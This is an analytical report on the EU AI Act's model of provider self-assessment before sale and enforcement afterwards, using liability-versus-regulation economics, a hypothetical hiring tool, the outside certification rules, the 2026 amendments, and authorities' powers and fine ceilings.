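# Regulating AI by self-assessment and later penalties, and the shortage of independent auditors

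## How self-assessment, penalties and outside audit are supposed to work

In 2021 the European Commission, the European Union's executive, proposed a law on artificial intelligence under which most developers of high-risk AI would check their own systems before selling them, and national authorities would police the market afterwards. "High-risk" here mostly means software that makes or shapes serious decisions about people, such as ranking job applicants or scoring borrowers. The *Explanatory Memorandum* to the proposal defends this arrangement in one sentence, saying that thorough internal checks before sale, combined with strong enforcement afterwards, "could be an effective and reasonable solution".

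The European Commission gave three reasons for relying on self-assessment beforehand and enforcement afterwards: regulation of AI was at an early stage, the sector was very innovative, and expertise in auditing AI was only starting to build up. The first reason will weaken as regulation matures, and the third will too if enough people learn to audit AI. The point about innovation is more durable, since a technology that moved too fast for outside checks in 2021 may still do so in 2026. More than half of those who gave a view on enforcement in the Commission's public consultation favoured this arrangement, business associations especially.

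Self-assessment requires the developer to meet every legal requirement, document how it did so, run systems for managing quality and risk, and keep monitoring the product once it is on the market. The proposal required outside certification for only a minority of systems, mainly those that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data and those that serve as safety components in products such as machinery and medical devices. The European Commission noted that certifiers' capacity would have to grow over time even to handle these systems.

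The plan relies on strong enforcement after release, but enforcers need much the same skills as auditors. An official may have to decide, for example, whether a developer tested its hiring software properly for bias. A shortage of people who can audit AI is therefore also a shortage of people who can enforce the law. The European Commission estimated that supervision could take between 1 and 25 full-time staff per member state, depending on what each country already had. That is at most 675 people across all 27 countries.

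### Who checks, and who makes the firm pay

Auditors usually sort checks by the checker's relation to the product. In a first-party check, the developer examines its own system, perhaps with hired consultants. In a second-party check, the examiner has a stake in the deal and is typically a customer, such as a bank that tests a credit-scoring model before licensing it. In a third-party check, the examiner is independent of both. A third-party check counts as an audit only if it also has stated criteria and a reported conclusion. A professor who spends an afternoon trying to break a chatbot has done an evaluation, which is a test of what the system can do or tends to do, rather than an audit. An audit may include evaluations, but it also examines the organisation behind the system.

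Mökander, Axente and colleagues (2021), in *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring*, defined auditing more loosely, as any structured process that compares an organisation's or a system's behaviour with relevant norms, whoever carries it out. On that definition, the Commission had already proposed a Europe-wide auditing system in which developers would do most of the auditing themselves. Mökander and colleagues broadly welcomed the proposal, but asked for stronger institutional safeguards around the internal checks and for verifiable criteria in place of vague concepts. Both internal and external checks need such criteria, because nobody can confirm that a system is "sufficiently accurate" without knowing what level of accuracy is required.

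Later enforcement also takes different forms. A public authority can fine a firm for breaking a rule even if nobody was harmed, and the state keeps the money. Damages go to the victim, and a court awards them only if somebody was harmed and the harm can be connected to the firm.

Damages in turn depend on the liability rule. Under strict liability a firm pays for any harm it causes, while under negligence it pays only if it took less care than the court thinks it should have. Shavell (2008) pointed out in *Liability for Accidents*, a survey of the economics, that strict liability is easier for courts to apply because they need only observe the harm. In a negligence case they must also work out the right level of care and find out what the firm did. A firm that meets the standard of care pays nothing for the harm that remains, so negligence gives it no reason to limit how widely it sells the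 product. Shavell extended the point to anything a court would struggle to write into a standard of care, such as research and development.

### When penalties do the job and when they fall short

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, argued that the choice between making firms pay for harm and making them meet safety rules depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for the harm, whether it might escape being sued, and what each system costs to run.

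Knowledge favours liability when the firm understands its own product better than any official does. The firm can then pick the precautions that fit its case, and the threat of paying gives it a reason to look for them. Running costs tend to favour liability too, because they arise only when something goes wrong, whereas a regulator has to pay inspectors every year. (The advantage is smaller than it sounds. On the estimates that Shavell cited, the liability system consumes a dollar or more in legal and other costs for every dollar that reaches a victim.)

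The other two considerations favour rules. A firm with €10m in the bank loses no more from a €1bn disaster than from a €10m one. Lawyers call this the judgment-proof problem. A firm can also expect to avoid being sued when the harm is hard to trace to its source, or so thinly spread that no single victim bothers to sue. Shavell concluded that activities with significant hazards to health or the environment should face direct constraints.

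AI is a mixed case. Developers generally know more about their systems than regulators do, and the largest developers could pay for a great deal of harm. But a job applicant whom an algorithm ranked 400th will seldom learn that it did so, let alone why. And a small software company that sells such a tool to hundreds of employers may have few assets besides the code.

Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, turned the argument into algebra. Let x be what a firm spends on care, p(x) the chance of an accident given that spending, and h the harm if the accident happens. Society does best when x + p(x) × h is as small as possible. The firm minimises something else:

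x + p(x) × q × min{h, y}

Here q is the chance that somebody sues after the harm, and y is the firm's assets. The term min{h, y} is the smaller of the harm and the assets, since a firm cannot pay more than it owns. If q is 1 and the assets cover the harm, the firm's sum is the same as society's and it takes the right amount of care. If either condition fails, it takes too little care.

In the model, regulation falls short for a different reason. The regulator cannot see how dangerous each firm is, so it sets one standard for all of them, based on the average. Safer firms then spend too much on safety and more dangerous firms too little. Using both regulation and liability usually works better than using either alone, because the rule sets a minimum for everyone and the threat of damages pushes the more dangerous firms above it. The minimum can then be lower than if the rule were used alone.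 But when q or y is very low, the threat of damages pushes no firm above the minimum, so safety depends entirely on the rule.

Shavell also assumed that a firm must meet the standard before it may operate. The authority in his model therefore controls behaviour directly, and weak incentives do not undermine regulation. This assumption does not hold under self-assessment. The AI Act sets requirements before sale, but for most high-risk systems only the developer confirms that it has met them. The pressure to comply comes after sale, so a firm tempted to skip a requirement weighs the cost of compliance against the chance of discovery, much as it would weigh the chance of a lawsuit.

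### An invented example

A made-up example shows how much depends on that chance. Suppose an AI product has a 5% chance of causing €100m of harm, and a €2m precaution would cut the chance to 1%. The precaution would reduce the expected harm from €5m to €1m, so it is worth €4m to society, twice its cost.

The firm sees it differently. Let q be the probability that someone traces the harm to the firm and makes it pay, and L the amount it then pays. The precaution saves the firm q × 0.04 × L on average, so a firm that cares only about money takes it only if

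q × 0.04 × L ≥ €2m

At q = 25%, L must reach €200m, double the harm.

If a fine F for failing to take the precaution replaces damages, and q is the chance that an authority finds and penalises the breach, the condition becomes q × F ≥ €2m. The calculation no longer depends on the accident. At q = 25%, a fine of €8m is enough.

| Chance that the penalty follows (q) | Damages needed (L) | Fine needed (F) |
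|---|---|---|
| 100% | €50m | €2m |
| 50% | €100m | €4m |
| 25% | €200m | €8m |
| 10% | €500m | €20m |
| 2% | €2,500m | €100m |

Ordinary compensation, where L equals the €100m of harm, is enough here if at least half of all harms are traced to the firm. Below that, a court has to award more than the victims lost. Shavell's general correction is to multiply the harm by 1/q, which gives damages of €400m when q is 25%. The €200m in the table is enough to make the firm take this precaution, but not a more expensive one with the same effect. At €400m, the firm's saving from taking care equals the full benefit to society, so it would also take a €3m precaution with the same effect, as it should.

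No award can cost the firm more than it owns. If it owns €120m, q has to be at least 42% for the precaution to save it money. If it owns less than €50m, the threat of damages can't give it a financial reason to take the precaution, even if every harm is traced to it.

The fines look far cheaper, but the two columns depend on different chances of detection. When a delivery robot runs somebody over, the victim knows at once who did it, while an inspector might not have opened the manufacturer's file for years. The reverse is probably true of a hiring tool that discriminates slightly against thousands of people, because the individual victims cannot see the pattern but an official with the data could. Fines for breach suit cases like the hiring tool, provided somebody checks the data.

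Delay also weakens a penalty. If the €8m fine arrives five years after release and the firm discounts the future at 10% a year, the fine is worth about €5m when the firm makes its decision. A quarter of that is about €1.2m, so the firm skips the precaution. The fine would have to be nearly €13m to offset the delay.

### Unclear standards, and firms that write their own rules

These calculations assume that the firm knows exactly what the law requires, but with a new technology it often does not. *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson, 1990) addresses that problem. Economists had mostly treated rules beforehand and liability afterwards as substitutes, and recommended whichever cost less to run, although governments constantly use both. American drug makers, for example, must test a medicine before they can sell it and are still liable if it injures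 people. The paper justifies using both by pointing to uncertainty about the negligence standard, a reason that does not depend on bankruptcy or on victims failing to sue.

The working-paper version, Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987), explains the mechanism in detail. Extra care makes an accident less likely, and it also makes a finding of negligence less likely if an accident happens. Firms take too much care when the standard is nearly certain, because a little more care greatly reduces their chance of losing in court. They take too little when the standard is very uncertain, because more care hardly changes that chance.

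The invented firm can undershoot even if victims always trace the harm and sue, and it can afford to pay them all. If the law is clear, the firm might put its chance of losing at 90% without the precaution and 10% with it. Its expected bill is then €4.5m without the precaution and €2.1m with it, including the precaution's €2m cost, so it takes the precaution. If the law is so unclear that the chances are 45% and 40%, the expected bills are €2.25m and €2.4m, so the firm skips a precaution worth twice its cost.

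A minimum standard set in advance corrects this by making firms take more care. Kolstad and colleagues showed that, where regulators and courts both act, the minimum should usually sit below the ideal level of care, because liability makes up the difference. Their example of an uncertain field was genetic engineering, and AI is at least as good an example. However, a minimum standard makes matters worse where firms would already take more care than is ideal. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, also had to add a premise, which they considered mild, to complete the argument. The model further assumes that everyone knows the minimum and that the authority is certain to enforce it. A vague requirement that firms assess themselves meets neither condition, so the same uncertainty can weaken fines as well as damages.

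When officials do not know which precautions work, they can make planning the minimum requirement. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, distinguished rules that prescribe a technology, rules that prescribe a result, and rules that require a firm to study its own hazards, write a plan for controlling them and follow it. They called the last kind management-based regulation. It makes most sense where firms differ too much, or change too fast, for one technical rule to fit, and where the government cannot cheaply measure the outcome it cares about. Much of the AI Act follows this pattern, since it requires developers to set up a risk management system and leaves most of the technical choices to them.

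Two decades later, Coglianese and Crum (2025) recommended the approach for AI in *Leashes, not guardrails*. They argued that fixed guardrails are unrealistic for such a varied technology and that a flexible leash would work better, though it would protect other people only under firm, continuing oversight.

The older evidence is mostly about how tightly the government needs to control firms. Coglianese and Lazer worked out when a firm will plan honestly and carry out its plan. Sometimes planning uncovers savings, and light pressure is enough. A Massachusetts law required heavy users of toxic chemicals to plan reductions but not to act on the plans, and about 80% of the facilities in one survey reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified. Coglianese and Lazer thought that more often the firm gains from neither the planning nor the precautions, and the government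 has to check both.

American food safety was one of those harder cases. Under a scheme called HACCP, food processors had to identify and control the points where contamination could enter. The Food and Drug Administration visited fish processors once a year, but on about half of those visits the production line it had picked was not running, so the inspectors read the paperwork. Three years after the scheme began, most fish processors still had plans that broke the rules. The Department of Agriculture had inspectors in every meat and poultry plant it oversaw at all times, but it still struggled because they knew how to check carcasses by sight and smell but could not judge a microbiological plan. Its two largest inspection offices estimated that they might need up to five more years to review all the plans in their areas.

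This evidence comes from the scheme's first years, and fish plants differ from software companies. Still, the meat inspectors' experience is a warning against judging oversight by staff numbers alone. Coglianese and Lazer also saw a problem with relying on a firm's expertise, because the hazards that only the firm is equipped to find are often the ones it can most easily hide.

### What changes when the technology moves fast

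The rapid pace of change in AI strengthens the case for the Commission's model. When products change every few months, officials fall further behind developers in what they know. A detailed technical rule may be out of date before it takes effect and can tie firms to old methods, while a duty to manage risk stays relevant for longer. And if few people outside the companies can examine AI, it seems sensible to have them investigate signs of trouble instead of checking every product before launch.

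However, firms can know more than the regulator and still not know enough. In an extension of his model, Shavell considered a risk that the regulator understood and the firms did not. Firms that underestimate such a risk take too little care even when they expect to pay for all the harm. Suppose the invented firm wrongly believes that its precaution cuts the risk by 0.4 percentage points instead of 4. Even if it is certain to be held liable for the full €100m, it expects the precaution to save it only €400,000, so it has too little reason to spend €2m. A fine for skipping the precaution still works, because the firm only has to believe that an inspector will catch it. But the regulator must first know which precautions matter, and in AI it often learns this from the same companies.

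The Commission treated innovation as a reason to limit outside checks before sale. In *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009) made nearly the opposite case. They argued that courts make mistakes and that unpredictable lawsuits deter firms from useful activity. A safety standard set in advance can encourage that activity if compliance removes or reduces later penalties. On that view, a developer might welcome a demanding check if passing it reduced its liability in court. Self-assessment offers less of that reassurance, since a court or an authority may later disagree with the developer's own conclusion.

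Objections to relying on later penalties are mostly about harms that money cannot undo. Damages can compensate someone for a wrongly refused loan, but they cannot recover every copy of stolen model weights or bring back someone who died. Damages also may not cover very large harms, because even a rich company can lose no more than it owns. Responsibility is hard to assign when one company trains a model, another adapts it and a hospital uses it on patients. Judgments can also take several years, and by then the system may no longer exist and the firm will have made the same decision about each of its successors.

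Kolstad and colleagues would rely on rules alone, without liability, where victims have no chance of suing successfully. One example was a harm so new that nobody can say whom it affects or how, though people suspect it could be catastrophic. Another was a loss that a great many people suffer but that is so small for each of them that they might not notice it. Arguments about frontier models tend to concern the first kind of harm, and arguments about hiring and credit software the second. Depending on penalties after the event is risky in both cases.

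### What an outside audit adds

In the example, an audit raises q, the chance of discovery, and allows a breach to be found earlier. Suppose an auditor examines the product before release, notices a missing precaution eight times out of ten and tells the authority. The authority alone would find the breach a quarter of the time. If the two act independently, the chance of discovery rises to 85%, and the fine needed falls from €8m to about €2.4m. If the law also forbids sale without a clean report, the threat of a fine matters even less, because the firm loses revenue until it fixes the problem. That loss comes before anyone is hurt and doesn't require a court.

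Coglianese and Lazer also listed practical advantages. A specialist who audits many similar firms learns faster than an inspector who rarely sees each one, and private auditors can stretch a small public budget. Even voluntary audits may help, because firms that decline them are probably riskier on average, and the government can inspect those first.

An audit's effect depends on what happens to the findings. A confidential report to the developer's own managers may alert them to a risk, but it does not make the authority more likely to find the breach. The effect also depends on the auditor, who is usually paid by the company being audited. Coglianese and Lazer thought private certifiers probably had an incentive to be at least slightly more lenient than government inspectors. The regulator then has to judge whether the firm complied and, if it did not, whether the auditor should have noticed.

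A bad audit can be useless if the authority relies on it. If an auditor catches a missing precaution only 20% of the time, and the authority trusts clean reports and cuts its own detection rate from 25% to 5%, the combined chance of discovery is 24%, slightly lower than without the auditor.

Every firm has to pay for a good audit, including those that would have taken the precaution anyway. Suppose an audit by the competent auditor costs €300,000, and one firm in ten would otherwise skip the precaution. Getting such a firm to take it gains society €2m, which is the €4m of avoided harm minus the cost of the precaution. Averaged over all the firms, the gain is €160,000 per audit, about half the fee. The audit breaks even only if nearly one firm in five would otherwise skip the precaution. If the possible harm is €1bn instead of €100m, and everything else stays the same, the gain is about €3m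 per audit, ten times the fee.

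## The EU AI Act before sale: providers assess themselves

Under the AI Act, a system's category determines whether it needs an outside check before sale. Most stand-alone high-risk software does not need one. Facial recognition systems do for now, and AI inside a lift or medical device goes through the procedure that already applies to that product.

Article 43 sets out these categories, and Annex VI describes in about a hundred words how a provider checks itself. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's consolidated text, shows both as they have stood since the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. The same regulation postponed these duties to December 2027 at the earliest.

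### One hiring tool, from classification to sale

A hypothetical company with 40 employees sells software that ranks job applications. An employer uploads a few hundred CVs, and the software gives each one a score out of 100. Under the Act, the company is the provider and the employer is the deployer.

The company starts by classifying the tool. Annex III lists eight areas in which AI usually counts as high-risk, including education, law enforcement and employment. Software for filtering job applications or evaluating candidates falls under employment, so the tool is high-risk unless an exemption applies.

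Next, the company needs a quality management system, a set of written procedures for designing, testing and documenting its products, handling data and risk, and monitoring the products after sale. A firm of 40 people may have simpler procedures than a large one. The 2026 amendment also lets independent small and medium-sized firms meet some of the requirements in a simplified way, which only the very smallest firms could do before.

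The company also has to write the detailed technical documentation that Annex IV requires. For this tool, the file should explain what the software optimises for, where the old applications in the training data came from and how they were labelled as good or bad. It should also report how accurate the scores are for particular groups of people, cover potentially discriminatory effects and include test logs dated and signed by the responsible staff.

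The company then assesses itself under Annex VI. It verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements and examines the documentation to judge whether the tool does too. It also verifies that the documentation matches how it developed the tool and how it monitors the tool after sale. The company should have tested the software during development, and Annex VI doesn't require new tests. It also doesn't require a reviewer who wasn't involved in development, so the engineer who chose the training data may also approve that choice.

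If the provider is satisfied that the tool complies with the Act, it signs an EU declaration of conformity saying so and taking sole responsibility for the claim. It then adds the CE marking, which also appears on toys and phone chargers. Finally, it registers the tool in an EU database, where the entry needs no approval before sales begin. The entry includes the tool's trade name, its purpose, a short description of the data it uses and how it works, the declaration and the instructions for use.

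### What outsiders have seen by then

Employers and applicants can read the instructions, which must give the company's own figures for the tool's accuracy and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups. The Act does not require anyone outside the company to read the file or examine the test logs, training data, model or quality management system before the tool starts ranking people, though an authority can demand the file later.

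Suppose the company tested the tool on 20,000 old applications to engineering firms and now sells it to hospitals. The test found no gap between the scores of men and women, but the company never compared applicants over 55 with younger ones. A competent auditor would probably spot both problems by reading the test log. Annex VI requires only the company's own staff to read the log, and the company's entry in the database could look just like that of a competitor that tested properly.

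This doesn't mean that most companies will cheat. An honest company that has to explain in writing why an accuracy measure suits hospitals may notice that it doesn't. The file also helps later enforcement, because it gives inspectors signed records, so they don't have to reconstruct what happened. But internal control doesn't make anyone other than the provider more likely to find a missing precaution before sale.

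Self-assessment has an advantage for products that change quickly. The Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning any change of purpose or an unplanned change that affects compliance. A company that replaces the language model inside its tool every four months can repeat an internal check in days, whereas a certifier would have to examine each change before approving it. But the company is also the one that first decides whether a change was substantial. For systems that keep learning after sale, changes that the provider described in advance don't count as substantial.

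### How a provider concludes that its system is not high-risk

Article 6(3) exempts systems in the Annex III areas that pose no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. To qualify, a system must do at least one of four limited jobs. In recruitment, these might look as follows:

- a narrow procedural task, such as sorting applications by vacancy;
- improving something a person has already done, such as correcting the grammar in a recruiter's letter;
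- detecting patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement, such as pointing out that this year's shortlists differ from last year's;
- preparing for an assessment, such as translating CVs before a recruiter reads them.

The exemption never applies to systems that profile people, which means using personal data to evaluate things such as their performance at work. The ranking tool does this, so it stays high-risk.

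Many products are harder to classify. For example, a provider might describe software that condenses each CV into five lines as preparation, but a recruiter with 400 applications may read only the summaries, and an applicant could miss out on an interview because the summary left out a qualification. One could also argue that choosing what to include in the five lines already evaluates the applicant.

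The provider first decides whether its software is high-risk. If it concludes that the software is not, it needs no quality management system, technical documentation or internal control under the Act's high-risk rules. It must still write down its reasoning before sale, register the system and give the reasoning to an authority on request.

Until July 2026, the registration rules also required a short summary of that reasoning. The European Union's legislators then deleted this requirement, along with the requirement to list the countries where the provider sells the system. They still called registration crucial for market surveillance and public accountability, but wanted it to be simpler and more proportionate. Providers will now state which of the four conditions they relied on, but not why it applies. The change spares them little work, since they must write the full assessment anyway,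 and officials looking for doubtful exemptions will have to request the reasons from each company.

Guidance on these borderline cases was also late. The Act gave the Commission until 2 February 2026 to publish guidelines with practical examples, but the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) appeared on 19 May. These guidelines are not binding. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) state that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

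### Biometric systems and the outside certifier

Biometrics is the only area in Annex III where the Act may require an outside check. It covers systems that identify people at a distance, sort them into categories by their physical features or infer their emotions. Providers of these systems may have to follow Annex VII instead of Annex VI and hire a notified body, which is a certifier designated by a member state.

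| | Internal control (Annex VI) | Notified body (Annex VII) |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management system | The provider verifies it | The notified body assesses it and must examine later changes |
| Technical documentation | The provider examines it | The notified body examines it and can demand more evidence |
| Tests | No new tests | The notified body can order more tests, and runs its own if the provider's are unsatisfactory |
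| Data and model | No outside access | Access to the data where relevant, and to the model itself as a last resort |
| After sale | The provider's own monitoring | Periodic audits by the notified body, with further tests if it wants them |
| Result | A declaration by the provider | A certificate valid for up to four years, as well as the declaration |

The notified body must refuse a certificate if the system does not comply. If the training data is at fault, the provider must retrain the system before applying again. A public authority acts as the notified body for systems intended for police, immigration or asylum authorities.

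A biometric provider can avoid outside assessment by fully applying harmonised standards. These are European technical standards that spell out the Act's general requirements in detail, and a system that follows them is presumed to comply. The Commission can also write "common specifications", which have the same effect. Providers cannot use this exemption yet because most of the standards do not exist. Once the standards bodies finish them, a company selling face recognition will be able to choose internal control, like the company with the hiring tool.

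This makes some sense, since clear criteria leave less to judgement. But an outside check is still needed, because a company can misapply a detailed standard as easily as a vague one and may have the same reasons to do so.

Article 43(6) empowers the Commission to extend outside checks to hiring software and the other Annex III systems by bringing them under all or part of Annex VII. It must first consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity and resources. The shortage of auditors, one of the Commission's arguments for self-assessment in 2021, is therefore also a legal reason for keeping it.

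### AI inside products that already have rules

For AI in products such as toys, lifts and medical devices, Article 43(3) requires the provider to use the product's existing conformity assessment procedure and add the AI requirements to it. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) analysed what this means in practice in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*. They work for the German Accreditation Body, which assesses the competence of certifiers, but wrote in their own names.

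EU product laws mostly draw on a common set of procedures, called modules and lettered A to H. Under module A, the manufacturer checks its own production. Under module B, a certifier examines the product's design, and under module H, the certifier approves and monitors the manufacturer's quality system. Jacobs and colleagues tabulated which modules, alone or in combination, a provider may choose for each type of product, and found every module from A to H somewhere in the product laws. Annex VII of the AI Act closely resembles module H1, which combines approval of the quality system with an examination of the design. Few of the older laws offer H1, and many allow procedures in which nobody has to audit the manufacturer's quality system.

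That may be good enough for an ordinary product. A certifier who has examined one valve knows a lot about the next 10,000 if the factory keeps making them the same way. Jacobs and colleagues argued that a single inspection is not enough for AI that keeps learning or whose workings nobody can follow. For example, user behaviour may gradually make such a system more biased. The certifier then needs to know how the company would detect this, and has to return later to check whether it did. The same objection applies to the hiring tool, because Annex VI requires only one check of the quality management system and no outside surveillance afterwards.

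For AI in products, the 2026 amendment largely closes this gap. The Commission's original proposal would have added an assessment of the quality system but dropped the duty to examine the AI's technical documentation. Jacobs and colleagues warned that this would reverse the problem, because a certifier could then approve the organisation without assessing the system. The adopted regulation requires both checks and adds surveillance of the quality system.

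Their other main objection, which still applies, concerns which products count as high-risk. AI in a product is high-risk only if the product's own law already requires a third-party check. The people who wrote those laws were mostly thinking of traditional hazards. If adding AI makes a previously harmless product dangerous, the product's classification usually stays the same.

Custom-made medical devices are the worst case that Jacobs and colleagues found. EU law exempts most of them from third-party assessment, even those in the highest risk class, unless they are implants. Custom diagnostic software whose mistakes could kill a patient can therefore escape both the outside check and the AI Act's high-risk requirements. Jacobs and colleagues call this a failure of legislative design that needs urgent correction. As staff of an accreditation body, they have a professional interest in certification,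 but the gap follows from the wording of the two laws.

Makers of certain toys and boats can assess their own products without a certifier if they apply harmonised standards. They will still be able to do so when the product contains high-risk AI, but they must also apply standards or common specifications that cover all the AI requirements. If the product needs a certifier, one that already assesses such products may also assess the AI, provided its earlier approval covered the necessary competence. That certifier has until 28 January 2028 to apply for designation under the AI Act.

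Machinery, one of the examples in the 2021 proposal, no longer follows this route. The European Union moved it to a second list, which already included vehicles and aircraft. For products on that list, the AI Act's requirements apply only once the sector's own rules include them. The Commission has to write those rules for machinery so that they apply by 2 August 2028.

### The critics, and the Commission's reasons

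Most academic criticism is about the software in Annex III. In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) objected that technical standards bodies with no background in fundamental rights would write the rules that matter, and that most providers would then check themselves against those rules out of public view.

The Commission defends self-assessment as consistent with product law. Jacobs and colleagues recount that it had wanted since 2020 to build on existing product checks so that no manufacturer would have to go through two procedures. European product law has long left technical detail to standards bodies and allowed makers of many goods to assess themselves. This argument is good for AI in lifts but much weaker for hiring software, which had no earlier product procedure to be consistent with. Faults in hiring software are also harder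 to notice than a lift stopping between floors, because a rejected applicant cannot see how the software scored everyone else.

The Commission can object that the extra safeguards Mökander and colleagues asked for would burden companies. In 2021 it estimated that complying with the requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, and that verification could add €3,000 to €7,500, or roughly 2% to 4% of the system's value. Verification costs add up if every new version needs another check, though they are not prohibitive for a product that stays the same for years.

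The verifiable criteria that Mökander and colleagues also wanted can reduce the burden of compliance, because a company that knows how to measure bias, and what result is acceptable, spends less on lawyers and consultants than one that has to guess. The European Union's legislators came close to conceding this in 2026, when they gave the late standards as one reason compliance was more burdensome than expected.

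Smuha and Yeung (2024) argued more broadly in *The European Union's AI Act* that many of the Act's key provisions delegate regulatory work to AI providers without adequate oversight or means of redress for the people affected. The Commission's best reply is that hardly anyone can audit AI, so requiring an audit of every hiring tool would produce queues or worthless certificates.

The shortage of auditors was a sensible reason not to require audits of everything at once. It is a less convincing reason to make self-assessment permanent, because certifiers have little reason to train people for checks that no law requires, and Article 43(6) sets no deadline for the Commission to reconsider. The Act could also add safeguards that need no auditors, such as requiring a second person inside the company to do the Annex VI check or requiring providers to publish a summary of their bias tests.

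Jacobs and colleagues note that scholars have also criticized outside certification because it leaves assessments to private bodies that have contracts with the providers they assess. Under Annex VII, the provider chooses its notified body. The 2026 amendment makes the Commission responsible for assessing some systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models, but a notified body still carries out these assessments and the provider pays it directly.

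### Late standards and postponed duties

The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for the necessary standards in May 2023. They missed the first deadline in April 2025 and a second that August, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026. The first standard, EN 18286, came out in July 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a standard for quality management systems at organisations in any sector that provide AI. It became a harmonised standard on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation.

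The standards bodies were still developing all the others in October. A provider can therefore follow a harmonised standard for organising its work, but not yet for deciding whether a system is accurate enough or its training data good enough, which are the difficult questions for the company with the hiring tool.

Getting from the request to one harmonised standard took almost three and a half years. This delay supports the Commission's view that it is hard to keep detailed rules up to date with AI. It also weakens the case for self-assessment. Even without a standard, an auditor who sees 50 hiring tools can learn what good testing looks like, while a small company may only ever see its own tool.

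The duties for Annex III systems, including hiring software, were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union's amendment, which took effect six days before that, postponed them to 2 December 2027. It also postponed the duties for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

In the recitals, the introductory paragraphs that give the reasons for a law, the legislators blamed the delay on late standards and on slow progress in setting up national authorities and national arrangements for conformity assessment. They also mentioned delays in common specifications and other guidance. Self-assessment therefore had to wait for much of the public work it was supposed to make unnecessary.

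Many systems will not need an assessment even in December 2027. If the company lawfully sells at least one copy of its hiring tool before the new date, it can keep selling the same version without meeting the high-risk requirements until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. Systems for private employers have no such deadline, so a provider has a reason to launch early and then delay major changes, including ones that would make the tool fairer.

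No provider of hiring, credit-scoring or other high-risk software has yet had to carry out an Annex VI assessment. For at least another year, the self-assessment model that the Commission proposed in 2021 will remain untested for most of the systems it was meant to govern.

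## The EU AI Act after sale: authorities, fines and damages

After the hiring tool goes on sale, its provider can still face pressure to fix a fault. Public authorities can order changes and impose fines under the AI Act, and people who suffer harm can sue under other laws. The Act's high-risk duties don't start until December 2027, so authorities can't yet enforce them for this tool. Enforcement has begun for general-purpose models, the large models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude.

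### How a fault would come to light

The tool's provider tested it on applications to engineering firms, sold it to hospitals and never compared its results for applicants over 55 with those for younger ones. Suppose the tool ranks older nurses too low.

The provider has the first chance to notice the age gap. It must run a post-market monitoring system, collecting and reviewing experience from the tool's use so that it can correct faults quickly. The hospitals must also monitor the tool and tell the provider about risks they find. But neither will discover the gap unless somebody compares the scores by age, and the provider may not think to do this if it didn't before the sale.

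If the provider does find the gap, it probably has to report it. The definition of a "serious incident" in Osborne Clarke's consolidated text covers deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. It also covers breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, such as age discrimination at work. The provider must tell the national authority within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident, or within 10 days if somebody died. A provider that monitors carefully therefore has more to report than one that barely monitors. Failing to monitor is itself a breach, but an inspector has to discover it.

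Anyone with grounds to believe that a company has broken the Act can complain to an authority, even if the breach did not harm them. The hospital must tell applicants that it uses the tool, and a rejected nurse can ask what part the tool played in the decision. A trade union that collected many such cases might notice the age gap, and so might an employee of the provider.

Some complaints go to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models and certain systems built on them. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, explains that consumers, companies and public interest groups can use the office's complaint tool. Complainants have to identify themselves, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. Only a separate whistleblower channel allows anonymity, which matters because a company's own staff are most likely to have seen the test log.

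### From the file to an order

An authority that opens a case can demand the technical documentation and the training, validation and test data, through a remote connection if necessary. It can demand source code only if it needs the code to judge compliance and has already tried tests and checks based on the data and documents.

The hiring tool's file would probably be enough to raise suspicion, because the log shows 20,000 engineering applications and no comparison by age. Proving the fault is more work, because somebody has to obtain nurses' applications, run them through the tool and decide whether a difference in scores reflects age or something relevant, such as recent training.

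If the authority concludes that the tool poses a risk and breaks the rules, it orders the provider to correct, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days. Withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall also covers products that customers already have and, for software, may mean disabling it. If the provider does nothing, the authority can restrict or ban the tool in its own country and notify the other countries' authorities, which must do the same if nobody objects within three months. An authority can also re-examine a provider's conclusion that its software is not high-risk, and fine the provider if it misclassified the software to avoid the requirements.

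If one company makes both the hiring tool and the general-purpose model it runs on, the AI Office has sole responsibility, and a national authority that suspects a breach has to ask it to step in. The AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will. If it takes the full four months, a provider that replaces its language model that often would already be selling a different version.

The AI Office can inspect a company's premises, appoint outside experts and auditors, and accept binding commitments from the company instead of finding a breach. It can also charge a company that broke the rules the full cost of supervising it, but the Commission still has to pay for any inspection that finds no breach.

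### What the fines are worth

Article 99 sets the maximum fine for most companies at a fixed amount or a share of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the maximum is the lower of the two.

| Breach | Ceiling | Firm with €10m turnover (lower amount) | Firm with €10bn turnover (higher amount) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited uses of AI | €35m or 7% | €0.7m | €700m |
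| Most other duties, including those for high-risk systems | €15m or 3% | €0.3m | €300m |
| Incorrect or misleading information to authorities | €7.5m or 1% | €0.1m | €100m |

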